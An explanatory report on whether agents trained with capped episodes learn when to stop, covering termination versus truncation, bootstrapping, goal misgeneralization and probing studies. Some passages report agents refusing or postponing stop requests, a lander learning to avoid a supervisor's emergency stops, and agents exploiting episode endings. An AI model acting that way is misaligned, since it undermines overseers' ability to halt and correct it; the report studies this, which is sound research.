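# Do agents trained on episodes with stopping conditions learn to stop?

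## What is a stopping condition, and what would it mean to learn one?

A stopping condition is a condition under which an artificial agent's run should end, or does end. Agents that learn by trial and error nearly always train in runs of limited length. A run ends when the agent reaches its goal, hits a limit on steps or text, or declares the task done. People then give these agents longer, less structured tasks, with different limits or none, and expect them to still stop at the right time. Training in limited runs may have taught the agent a rule about when to stop that still holds in the new conditions, or only a cue that coincided with that rule during training. It may also have taught the agent nothing about stopping, because the surrounding software ended the runs.

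### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through reward. The agent observes its environment and takes an action, then receives a numerical reward and a new observation. The agent's policy maps what it has observed to a probability for each available action, and training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more reward. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze, and the environment resets after each episode. Work on coding agents often calls an episode a "rollout", which *SERA* (2026), a paper on training such agents, defines as one complete execution from receiving the issue to submitting a solution.

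The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k}\, R_{t+1+k}$$

Here $R_{t+1+k}$ is the reward that arrives k + 1 steps after time t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward fifty steps from now is multiplied by about 0.61. All rewards after the episode ends are zero.

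An agent's readiness to finish depends partly on the reward design, even before anyone sets a limit. Suppose a maze gives a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor γ of 1. An agent that wanders for a thousand steps before escaping gets the same return as one that walks straight out, so it has no incentive to finish sooner. A discount factor below 1, or a reward of −1 per step, provides that incentive.

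### A language model in a loop

The agents that matter most here are language models that use tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent runs. Software called the harness sends the model its instructions and the history so far. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a request to run a command, or a message for the user. The harness executes any tool call, adds the output to the history and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

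Anthropic's developer guide to the same kind of loop describes a run on the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". On the first turn the model runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the two relevant files, edits one and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth turn it replies in plain text that it has fixed the bug. The loop ends because this reply contains no tool call. The test results affect when the loop ends only by influencing what the model writes.

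Other harnesses use other stop actions. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed seventeen agent frameworks and found that thirteen normally stop when the model produces a signal: a set phrase in its text, a reply without tool calls, or a call to a special finishing tool. Three use their own code to determine when to stop, and the last had too little documentation to classify. The survey chose frameworks for coverage rather than by sampling, so its counts show that stopping on a model's signal is a common design but don't estimate the share of all frameworks that use it.

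### Four kinds of stopping condition

A completion condition is the state in which the task counts as done. In the example above, the condition is that the tests in auth.ts pass. In most current harnesses, the agent itself has to judge that the condition holds and then take the stop action.

With a cap, the harness stops the run. Wang and colleagues call a cap a "backstop, not evidence of task completion". Anthropic's harness accepts a maximum number of turns, and a maximum of two would have stopped the auth.ts run before the edit. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an agent that had to research and write a market brief under an enforced spending limit of ten cents. The harness paused it at twelve cents, because it checks spending only between requests to the model, and by then the agent had made eleven tool calls and written nothing. Avilla raised the limit to five dollars, and the agent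 picked up where it had left off and finished on its own at $1.83. In the log, the reason for the first stop is "budget_reached" and the reason for the second is "end_turn"; only the second was the agent's doing.

Avilla's title uses "budget" for what this report calls a cap. In this report, a budget is an amount the agent is told to stay within, whether or not anything enforces it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes one such feature, in which the model sees a running countdown of the tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes) left for the whole job and is supposed to pace itself and wrap up in time. The documentation calls the countdown "a soft hint, not a hard cap", so it is up to the agent to stop.

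A stop request is an instruction, given during a run, to cease work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts such requests into half-finished tasks. The wordings range from "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task." to a notice that the requesting team has cancelled the job. Stopping is again up to the agent, which may stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the sender's signature. A user who kills the process is not making a stop request but carrying out the harness's stop by hand. One of the wordings is also a budget notice, since it reports that token usage has reached 95% of the allocated budget before ordering the agent to terminate. Real deployments will also mix kinds of stopping condition.

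An agent left to decide for itself when to stop may never stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that kept querying a model for as long as the model requested web searches. The program had no limit on the number of rounds, so it could exit only if the model's output happened to change. The paper's scan of 6,549 agent repositories found 68 confirmed failures of this type in 47 projects. A cap on the number of rounds is the sensible engineering fix, but it also hides what the agent would have done without one, which is the question here.

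### Termination and truncation

Reinforcement learning has separate terms for an ending that belongs to the task and one that comes from outside. The usual reference is Gymnasium, an open-source library that gives learning algorithms a standard interface to their environments. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, define termination as an ending that depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or failure at the task, and truncation as an ending caused by a time limit when the episode could have continued. A separate piece of code wrapped around the environment counts the steps and signals truncation. This wrapper is the only source of the signal unless the environment defines a truncation of its own, according to Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit*.

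Whether an ending counts as termination or truncation depends on whether it is part of the task's definition, which doesn't always match the split between state and time. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* also counts a robot leaving the permitted area as truncation, because that boundary lies outside the task as formally defined. A time limit that is part of the task counts as termination, and the agent's observations must then include the time remaining.

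Towers and colleagues illustrate the stakes with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the best policy spends everything on those laps, even if the car would crash just past the line. If the finish is a truncation, training pushes the agent to drive as though the race went on, which is slower and safer. The cars and the track are the same in both cases. (The difference enters through how the learning algorithm values the last state, a matter for the next section.)

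For years, Gymnasium's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, used a single "done" signal for both endings and left the distinction in a side field that many implementations ignored. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four search results for tutorials on one popular algorithm in July 2022 handled the two endings correctly.

In these terms, a language-model agent's run terminates if the agent ends it with its own stop action and is truncated if it hits the cap. A budget or a stop request does not end the run until the agent acts on it.

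### An agent that stops by step 45

Suppose a team trains a coding agent to fix bugs, with one bug report per episode. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the patch it submits passes the project's tests, and 0 otherwise. After every tool call the harness displays a counter, such as "step 12 of 50", and at step 50 it ends the run with no submission and no reward. By the end of training the agent nearly always submits by step 45.

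The set-up is invented but ordinary. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a project that turns scientific codebases into training environments, also uses a limit of fifty turns. At least five different things could lie behind the agent's record:

1. The agent respects the cap. It takes account of the limit, whatever its size and however the information arrives, and submits in time. Given thirty steps it would submit within thirty, and given two hundred it would use more than 45 where the bug needed them.
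2. It has a habit of length. Runs that earned reward tended to end somewhere around step 40, and it now winds up at about that point regardless.
3. It obeys the counter on display. This looks the same as respecting the cap for as long as the display is there and correct.
4. It stops when the work looks finished, with a patch written and the tests it ran passing. The training bugs simply did not take more than 45 steps, and the cap never came into it.
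5. It has learned nothing about stopping. The model already closed its work with a final message before this training began, most of the bugs were short, and the harness disposed of the rest.

The fifth is easy to underrate. In *ScienceIDE*, a run that exhausts its limit still counts towards the average against which other attempts at the same task are scored, but its tokens are left out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The model is therefore never directly penalised for anything it did in that run. Runs that finished successfully may gain by the comparison, which leaves some indirect pressure to finish. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a training recipe for software-engineering agents, the harness submits and tests whatever is in the repository when a run hits its limit. This ended a collapse in training caused by zero rewards for unfinished work, but it also means that an agent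 can earn reward on a run it never chose to end.

Mixtures are also possible, and perhaps more likely than any pure case. For example, an agent might end short runs when the task appears complete, but start relying on the counter in long ones.

### What "learned" means here

In this report, an agent has learned a stop rule if it takes the stop action when the rule applies, in conditions where the proxies conflict with the rule and nothing enforces it.

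An agent that has learned a stopping condition stops when the rule applies, and not before. An agent that submits an empty patch at step 1 never overruns, but it hasn't learned when to stop, so premature stops count against an agent as much as overruns do.

The definition also needs to name the rule. An agent that stops when its work looks finished is following a proxy if the rule is "submit before the limit". If the rule is "submit when the bug is fixed", the agent comes close to following the rule itself, and departs from it only when it misjudges whether the bug is fixed. The same agent can pass on one rule and fail on the other, so we can't say whether it "learned to stop" without specifying the rule.

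An experimenter can design a test in which the stopping rule conflicts with a proxy, such as the counter or the usual episode length, but only if somebody has thought of that proxy. Passing such tests rules out the proxies they cover, but the agent may still be relying on another one.

To test an agent without enforcement, removing the cap may not be enough. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent while a second model kept improving its harness. The additions to the harness included automatic messages reminding the agent to reserve steps for checking and submission. Removing the evolved tools and messages after training, with the model's weights unchanged, lowered scores on bug-fixing benchmarks by up to 7.7 percentage points. That figure covers all the additions together, so it does not isolate the effect of the reminders.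 Still, what looks like an agent's good habit can come partly from its harness, and the test has to account for reminders to wrap up, which are at least cues.

The definition does not refer to what happens inside the network, so an agent could meet it without having any internal quantity that an investigator would recognise as "steps left".

### Why the training record cannot decide

All five explanations predict roughly the same behaviour on the training bugs, which is to submit by step 45. Let ε be the share of training episodes in which a policy that follows the rule and one that follows some proxy would behave differently. In every other episode the two policies take the same actions and earn the same reward. Since each episode's reward is between 0 and 1, their expected returns differ by at most ε. If the policies behave differently in one episode in two hundred, the gap is at most 0.005,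 which gives training almost no basis for favouring either one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the general point that when situations that distinguish a proxy from the true goal are rare in training, a policy that pursues the proxy is approximately optimal by the usual standard.

The best-known demonstration is a video game agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far end, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. Outside those conditions, it could still get through levels but did not pursue the coin. An agent that had learned to pursue the coin would have done equally well in training. Similarly, an agent trained with a stop rule may learn to stop at step 45 rather than to follow the rule.

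The cap makes the record even weaker evidence. The harness ends every run by fifty steps, so even an agent with no disposition to stop would never exceed that number. The informative figure is the share of runs that the agent ended itself, but logs do not always preserve it. OpenHands, a widely used coding harness, sets a run's status to "finished" when the agent replies with text and no tool call. Its code defines "finished" as having completed the task, and has a separate status for an agent that is stuck. Wang and colleagues point out that a run in which the agent stops calling tools halfway through the task is therefore logged as a completion.

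More episodes of the same sort would only measure more precisely a number that every candidate explanation predicts. The useful evidence in the record comes from the few runs in which the bug was still plainly unfixed at step 44. If the agent submitted a half-finished patch at step 48 in those runs, apparent completion is a poor explanation for why it stopped. The agent could still have been respecting the step limit, obeying the counter, or habitually stopping near the usual length. Separating these explanations requires episodes in which the limit, the counter and the usual length point to different steps.

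## What does training teach an agent about the end of an episode?

The same time limit can teach an agent quite different things, depending on what the learning algorithm assumes happens after the episode ends. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) gives a formal account of this.

### Valuing the last state

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there on. After every step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the state the agent has just left towards a target y, which is the reward r plus the discounted estimate for the next state, s′. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. When an episode ends, the agent never acts in s′, so the algorithm needs a rule for what value to give s′ in the target.

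Pardo and colleagues argue that the rule depends on why there is a limit. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as when a robot has to get as far as it can in 300 steps. Nothing after the limit counts, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. For such a time-aware agent, at step t of an episode with limit T, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at every ending, including the time limit} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat{v}(s', T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

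where the estimate v̂ depends on both the state and the time remaining.

In other cases the limit is only a convenience. Frequent resets show the agent more varied situations, but the aim is a policy that works indefinitely. The target is then

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at terminations} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including timeouts} \end{cases}$$

In what Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping, the algorithm responds to a timeout by adding the estimated value of the state in which the episode stopped, as if the agent were going to continue from there. Towers and colleagues say that algorithms should handle Gymnasium's truncation signal in the same way.

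Pardo and colleagues often found neither of these in practice. Standard implementations treated the timeout as a termination and didn't tell the agent how much time was left.

### State aliasing and the Last Moment problem

An agent without a clock can't distinguish a state with one step left from the same state with a hundred steps left, although the returns that follow are very different. This is a case of state aliasing. Some of the training targets for the state include future rewards and others don't, so the agent's value estimate settles near an average that may be wrong for both situations. In a pole-balancing task with a limit of 1,000 steps, the time-aware agent learned values that fell as time ran out, while the agent without a clock learned one constant value.

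Timeouts appear random to an agent that can't observe the time step, and their probability in a given state depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent stays in its starting state for all T steps, one in T visits to that state ends the episode, but if it always leaves at once, none do. The apparent rules of the environment therefore change as the agent learns.

The simplest illustration in the paper is the Last Moment problem, which has two states. The agent starts in state A. At each step it can stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap in which every further step costs 1. Ignoring discounting, a jump at step k of T pays

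$$1 - (T - k)$$

With T = 5, jumping at step 1 earns a reward of −3, jumping at step 4 earns 0 and jumping at step 5 earns 1. The best policy is to wait four steps and then jump. An agent that can't tell the time can't follow this policy, because state A looks the same at every step. Its best option is to stay in A and earn no reward. Jumping at random doesn't help, because the early jumps lose more than the occasional jump at step 5 gains.

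Pardo and colleagues remark that if the limit never varies, the agent can use elapsed time instead of remaining time, and can count the steps itself. That is true of its performance in training. But an agent that has learned "jump at step 5" and one that has learned "jump when one step remains" then behave identically in every training episode, and they come apart only when the limit changes:

| What the agent learned | T = 3 | T = 5 (training) | T = 8 |
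|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at step 5 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Jump when one step remains | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never jump | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the limit is eight steps, the agent that counts to five spends three steps in the trap. If the limit is three, the episode ends before the agent jumps. Similarly, a coding agent that habitually submits around step 40 would submit nothing if the limit were 30 steps.

Showing the agent the remaining time does not guarantee that it learns the better rule, because the rule it learns from that input can still depend on the training limit. In their neural-network experiments, Pardo and colleagues gave the agent the remaining time scaled to between −1 and 1. Suppose the scale runs from 1 at the start to −1 at the limit, whatever the limit is. An agent trained with T = 5 learns to wait at −0.2, with two steps left, and to jump at −0.6, with one step left. With T = 8, two steps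 left becomes −0.5, a value the agent never saw in training. If it jumps there, it is one step early and gets 0.

### Three policies from one grid

The Two-Goal Gridworld shows how much depends on the choice of target. One corner of a small grid pays 50 and the opposite corner pays 20. Each move costs 1 and standing still is free. An episode ends at a goal or after three steps, and each one starts from a random cell. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents on this grid:

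- The time-aware agent heads for the nearest goal if it can get there in time, and otherwise stays where it is.
- The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always heads for the goal that pays 50, however far away it is.
- The standard agent, with no clock and with timeouts treated as terminations, heads for the nearest goal even when it has no chance of arriving.

The standard agent goes wrong because bootstrapping gives value to cells from which it can't reach the goal in time. The cell next to the larger goal is correctly valued at 49. For cells further out, the agent bootstraps from the next cell's value on about two moves in three and hits the time limit on the rest. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the paper's formula gives about 31 for a cell two steps away, 20 for three steps and 12 for four. A goal four steps away is unreachable in a three-step episode, so walking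 towards it only reduces the agent's reward.

Pardo and colleagues note that an agent could follow the best policy here without a clock by learning which cells are too far out. The lack of a clock instead causes problems during learning. Methods that score complete episodes, without bootstrapping, avoid the leak, but without a clock they still can't solve the Last Moment problem.

An agent that observes the time left can learn quite flexible behaviour when the best action depends on it. In another of the paper's tasks, a car sits in a slow queue nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue gives it a 50% chance of advancing at each step. Overtaking gives it an 80% chance, with a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. The time-aware agent learned to choose between them based on its distance from the exit and the time left. Agents that couldn't observe the time settled on different fixed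 mixtures of the two, depending on the random seed.

In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. Trained with a clock and a limit of 300 steps, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The dive gains distance, and the robot loses no reward for the fall that would follow because the episode is over. The agent learned to exploit the end of the episode in a way that would be harmful if the run continued.

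### Hopping past the limit

Partial-episode bootstrapping has the opposite effect on the same robot. After training in short episodes, the hopper kept going for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Pardo and colleagues capped the evaluation at a million steps so that it would finish. They give the length of the training episodes as 200 steps in their introduction and as 300 when describing the experiment. Both passages evidently describe the same result, and 300 is the safer figure because it comes with the details of the set-up.

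A second task, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, had no natural ending. Training episodes lasted 50 steps and test episodes lasted 1,000. The corrected agent reached far more targets than the standard one.

This correction is now routine. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls bootstrapping through time limits standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training routines, uses a successor value of zero when a step is terminated and a continuation value when it is truncated. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets episodes run past their nominal limit until discounting makes the missing rewards negligible. With rewards of at most 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, its formula gives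 688 extra steps.

These standard methods are all meant to keep the agent from learning the cap, by making the learned values come out as though there had been none. When an agent trained this way continues past its training limit, the training has worked as intended. An engineer who wants the agent to respect the limit has to make the limit part of the task and give the agent some way to track it.

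Many language-model agents learn from scores for whole runs, so there may be no estimate of the next state to correct. The closest equivalent is to exclude cut-off outputs from the loss, as *ScienceIDE* does.

### What happens beyond the cap

There is a more general argument that an enforced cap can't teach an agent to stop. If the harness always ends the run at step 50, training never includes a step 51, so no reward depends on what the agent would do there. Two policies that act identically for 50 steps earn the same return in every episode, even if one would then stop and the other would continue forever. What the agent does past the cap therefore depends on how it generalises.

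This seems right about the direct effect of reward, but training can still shape what the agent does at step 51. If the agent has no clock, step 51 may look just like step 20, where training has already taught it what to do. The hopper never experienced step 301 in training, but it had learned to hop in many similar states. Partial-episode bootstrapping extrapolates in the same way, filling in the missing future with a value learned from similar states.

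*IterResearch* (2025) deliberately keeps late rounds similar to early ones in a language-model agent for research tasks. The agent works from a report of bounded size instead of an ever-growing history. It trained on a limited number of rounds but could continue for up to 2,048. The proposed explanation is that a policy learned on short runs transfers to long ones as long as the states remain similar.

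Many other language-model agents see their whole history, and a long history doesn't look like a short one. For these agents, behaviour beyond the training length is much less settled. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, formalise a version of the problem for agents that learn by imitating a stronger model. Let $L_n(\pi)$ be a policy's expected imitation loss over the first n decisions of a run, and let $S_n$ be the set of policies that minimise it. If a full run has N decisions, the "temporal supervision bias" is

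$$B(n) = \sup_{\pi \in S_n} L_N(\pi) - \min_{\pi} L_N(\pi)$$

Several policies can be equally good on the first n decisions and still differ afterwards. B(n) is the excess loss of the worst of these policies over the full run. It is zero when training covers the whole run. Late stages vary more and are harder to learn from limited data, so the paper's bound on total error also includes a term that grows with the length of the training stretch.

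Dang and colleagues trained four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 59,407 completed runs, cut off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the copies succeeded in 78, 97, 111 and 110 attempts, in that order. The paper reports that short cut-offs made the model stop too early and long ones made it persist too long. In a web-scraping task, for example, the 4,000-token model never recovered after seeing the bug it was supposed to fix, and sometimes called it acceptable. Successful runs averaged 10.8 turns for the 12,000-token model and 12.7 for the 16,000-token model.

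The evidence about behaviour is weaker than the success counts. In a task involving the text editor Vim, the 16,000-token model averaged more turns than the 8,000-token model, as expected (23.1 against 13.0), but the 4,000-token model averaged the most, at 28.3. Each model made only eight attempts per task, and Dang and colleagues say that their bound does not explain the excess persistence.

One possible explanation for why a short cut-off produces premature stops is that it removes the endings of long runs from the training data. With a cut-off at 4,000 tokens, the model would see many long tasks without an ending and learn about finishing only from runs that finished within 4,000 tokens. Dang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it points to a gap in the general argument. Although a cap gives the agent no experience of what comes after it, it does affect which endings the agent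 learns from.

### When a cap does affect stopping

That selection matters most when the agent has a stop action. The agent can then end a run before reaching the cap, so training compares early stops with late ones. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained web-browsing agents whose six available actions included stopping with an answer. The training method kept only successful runs and made the agent more likely to repeat the actions in them. One agent trained with a cap of five steps often stopped too early when tested with a cap of thirty, with plenty of steps left.

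This agent learned only from runs that had succeeded within five steps, though it was never penalized for acting at step 6. Part of the effect may come from having less data, since a short step cap also produces fewer successes. The agent's performance also declined as training went on.

A larger experiment in the same paper compared caps of ten and thirty steps. During training, the agent with a cap of ten used fewer and fewer steps, while the agent with a cap of thirty drifted into long, aimless exploration. The ten-step agent solved 59.1% of tasks on a web-browsing benchmark and the thirty-step agent solved 45.2%, compared with 55.8% for the untrained model. An agent whose cap was raised from ten to thirty during training did best, solving 64.8%. Its runs first became shorter, then lengthened as the cap rose. The cap influenced when these agents stopped, but these results don't show that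 they had learned a rule about it.

The general argument also fails if unfinished runs lose reward. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer language-model agents, gives a fixed reward of −0.5 to any run that hits its token limit before the stop condition, and scores finished runs on quality and safety. A finished run therefore gets more reward than an unfinished one as long as its score is above −0.5. The incentive is milder for the coding agent that must submit by step 50, which earns 0 if it is cut off and 1 for a successful patch. In both cases reward favours stopping before the cap. But if the cap is always the same, an agent can avoid the loss just as well by habitually stopping at about the right length as by attending to the limit.

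Varying the limit can separate the two rules. Suppose that half of the Last Moment episodes last five steps and half last eight. An agent that always jumps at step 5 averages −0.5. One that always jumps at step 8 averages 0.5, because it never gets to jump in the short episodes. An agent that jumps when one step remains gets 1 every time. Training now favors the rule based on remaining time, if the agent can see how much time remains. An agent that can only count steps can average at most 0.5.

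An agent can learn to rely on proxies for time even when the time limit is visible and varies widely. Pardo and colleagues point out that agents without a clock often do fairly well because something else they observe, such as the distance covered, increases with time. They also note that in a task with a fixed start and no randomness, the best policy can rely on time alone and ignore the state. Training would not correct a habit of running for a set length in such a task, because the habit earns the maximum reward.

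Another exception arises when the agent can influence whether the outside stop happens. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor with an emergency stop. In one test they set the fine-tuning reward to zero, so the lander should have kept its original policy. Because the algorithm treated each emergency stop as a termination, the lander learned to avoid the stops anyway, and its success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues attribute this to the future reward that an agent loses when its episode ends. Their remedy is to treat the stop as a truncation, which changes the target from −e to −e + γV(s′), where e is 1 when the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise. The intervention can still carry a penalty, but the agent no longer loses its future reward as well.

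*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) presents an earlier model of outside termination and treats avoiding termination as desirable, because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. That makes sense if people stop the agent only when it behaves badly. It is less attractive if they may want to stop it for other reasons, so some training methods try to make agents indifferent to how long a run lasts.

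Episode endings can also reveal what the task is. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained agents on human judgements instead of the games' own scores. The researchers found that ending an episode when a robot falls over already gives the agent information about the task. In the robot tasks, they replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they hid the end of the episode from the agent.

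### Ending the episode by the nearest door

A cost per step is a common way to make an agent finish sooner, but it can also teach the agent to give up. Suppose the agent can end the episode now for nothing, or take n more steps at a cost of c each for a probability p of earning a reward R. Ignoring discounting, it does better to continue only if

$$pR > cn$$

Suppose a coding agent receives a reward of 1 for a working patch and a penalty of 0.02 per step. If it needs thirty more steps and has a 50% chance of success, continuing adds 0.6 in penalties for an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent does better to submit the unfinished patch immediately. If the penalty were 0.01 per step, the agent would do better to keep working.

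The same problem arises in imitation learning that infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed that common methods implicitly assign zero reward to everything after the end of an episode. The agent therefore learns to end the episode quickly if the inferred rewards are all negative, and to prolong it if they are all positive, for example by walking in circles near the goal. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this with a three-state task in which the agent can leave early or stay until the time limit. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards leaving does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version. According to *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023), ordinary reinforcement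 learning with negative rewards has the same problem, and can lead an agent to return to endings that count as failures.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes an agent in a room with four doors of different colours. Opening any door ended the episode, but only the red one counted as success. In one condition, the agent got the same negative reward, about −0.69, at every step and no information about which door was right. It learned to go to the nearest door. The paper's text gives the agent's success rate as 25%, the rate expected by chance, but the results table gives 38%.

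With the same constant penalty, the agent had a success rate of 100% in an empty room where the goal was the only exit. Because reaching the goal was the only way out, that result doesn't show whether the agent had learned to reach the goal or just to end the episode. In a third room, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was still closed. The agent's success rate in that room was zero. With a constant positive reward, the agents failed in all five environments in the study.

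Kostrikov and colleagues proposed learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of fixing it at zero. But in the four-door room this method succeeded only 26% of the time, and Jena and colleagues suspect that it could not distinguish between kinds of ending. A reward that could be positive or negative at each step, depending on how closely the agent matched the expert, raised success to 97%.

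A language-model agent with a stop action can end the episode at any step. Discounting encourages it to finish sooner, but more gently than a cost per step does. If a coding agent has a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1 in thirty steps, a discount factor of 0.99 makes that chance worth about 0.37 now, which is still more than the zero it would get for giving up. Without a cost per step, the value of trying shrinks as the reward gets further away, but it never becomes negative.

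*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) restates an older result that an endless task with discount factor γ is equivalent, on average, to an undiscounted task that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. At γ = 0.99, that is a 1% chance per step and an average length of 100 steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* builds on a similar idea, in which each constraint violation reduces the weight of future rewards without ending the run.

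Ribera Borrell and colleagues also derive the correct learning updates for episodes whose length depends on what the agent does. A common form of the update leaves out the expected length of the episode. Since this is a single positive factor, omitting it changes the size of each update but not its direction, and in the experiments it mainly affected how fast training converged. The newer theory does not change the main result about caps, but it shows how little an agent can learn about them from discounting. Discounting is equivalent to ending the episode with a constant probability at each step, so the expected number of remaining steps is the same at step 49 as at step 5, whereas a fifty-step cap gets closer with every step.

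## Do trained networks represent what a stop rule depends on?

An agent can respect a fifty-step cap only if it can tell how many steps it has taken. The harness may display the number. Otherwise the network has to work it out from the history and keep it up to date. Other stop rules depend on other quantities, such as how much of the task remains. If the input doesn't supply the quantity and the network doesn't represent it, the agent can't be following the rule, however well it did in training. Finding that the network represents the quantity doesn't show that the agent follows the rule, because the representation may have no effect on what the agent does.

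Researchers usually look for such quantities with a probe. They record the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally at each step, and train a small separate model to predict the quantity from them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that if a simple probe predicts a quantity accurately, that is evidence that the network encodes it in an easily accessible form. The experimenter needs to know the quantity's true value at every step, which is hard to determine for something like "progress on a bug fix".

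### A counter that the agent has to infer

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, avoided this problem by training agents on finite automata. Each task is one automaton, which has a handful of states and moves between them as it receives symbols. An episode lasts a set number of symbols. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols, whether it controls the current step, and the time remaining, but never the automaton's state. It earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

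In the parity task, the automaton accepts if the sequence contains an even number of 1s. In the mod-3 task, it accepts if the sequence, read as a binary number, is divisible by 3. The agent has to keep track of the parity or the remainder so far to know which symbol to choose when it gets control.

Since the experimenter knows the automaton, the best achievable success rate is computable. Let V(q, r) be the probability of success from state q with r steps left, δ(q, a) the state that follows q after symbol a, and p the probability that the agent is in control. V(q, 0) is 1 if q is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. For earlier steps,

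$$V(q,r) = p \max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-p)\, \mathbb{E}_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1)$$

where the second term averages over random symbols. On parity, the best player succeeds 75% of the time. Half the time it controls the last step and can make the count even, and the other half the outcome is a coin toss. Random play succeeds 50% of the time. Allchin reports success as a share of the best achievable rate, so random play scores 0.67 on parity, and it scores 0.48 on mod-3.

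The second measurement, the "probe gap", is how much more often a linear probe identifies the true state than always guessing the most common state would. The main network was recurrent, meaning it updates an internal memory after each symbol. When Allchin trained it directly on the correct states, it identified them with 100% accuracy, even in sequences four times as long as those in training. The network therefore has the capacity to track the state, so any failure to do so when trained with reward is a failure of learning.

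### What the reward taught

Training episodes were between 4 and 32 symbols long. Allchin compared two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, which is generally stronger. Each algorithm was tested both with the full final reward credited to every step and with the reward discounted for earlier steps. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Parity score | Parity probe gap | Mod-3 score | Mod-3 probe gap |
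|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

With direct supervision, the probe gap is about 0.46 on parity and 0.60 on mod-3, so even PPO recovered only part of the state, and its results varied a lot between runs. With full credit, A2C did no better than random play, and its network held almost no information about the state. Five times as much training raised the mod-3 score to 0.95 and the probe gap to 0.34, but changed nothing on parity. A network that hasn't learned a count may be stuck or may just need more training, and the two cases look the same early on.

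Larger counters were harder. For comparison, Allchin trained some agents with an additional loss for predicting the true state. PPO agents trained without that loss reached 99% of the comparison agents' probe gap on mod-3, 52% on mod-5, 61% on mod-7 and 31% on mod-11. Their score also fell, from 0.94 on mod-3 to 0.46 on mod-11. The PPO agents didn't always keep count in longer episodes either. On mod-3, they scored 0.75 at lengths of 65 to 128, with wide variation between runs.

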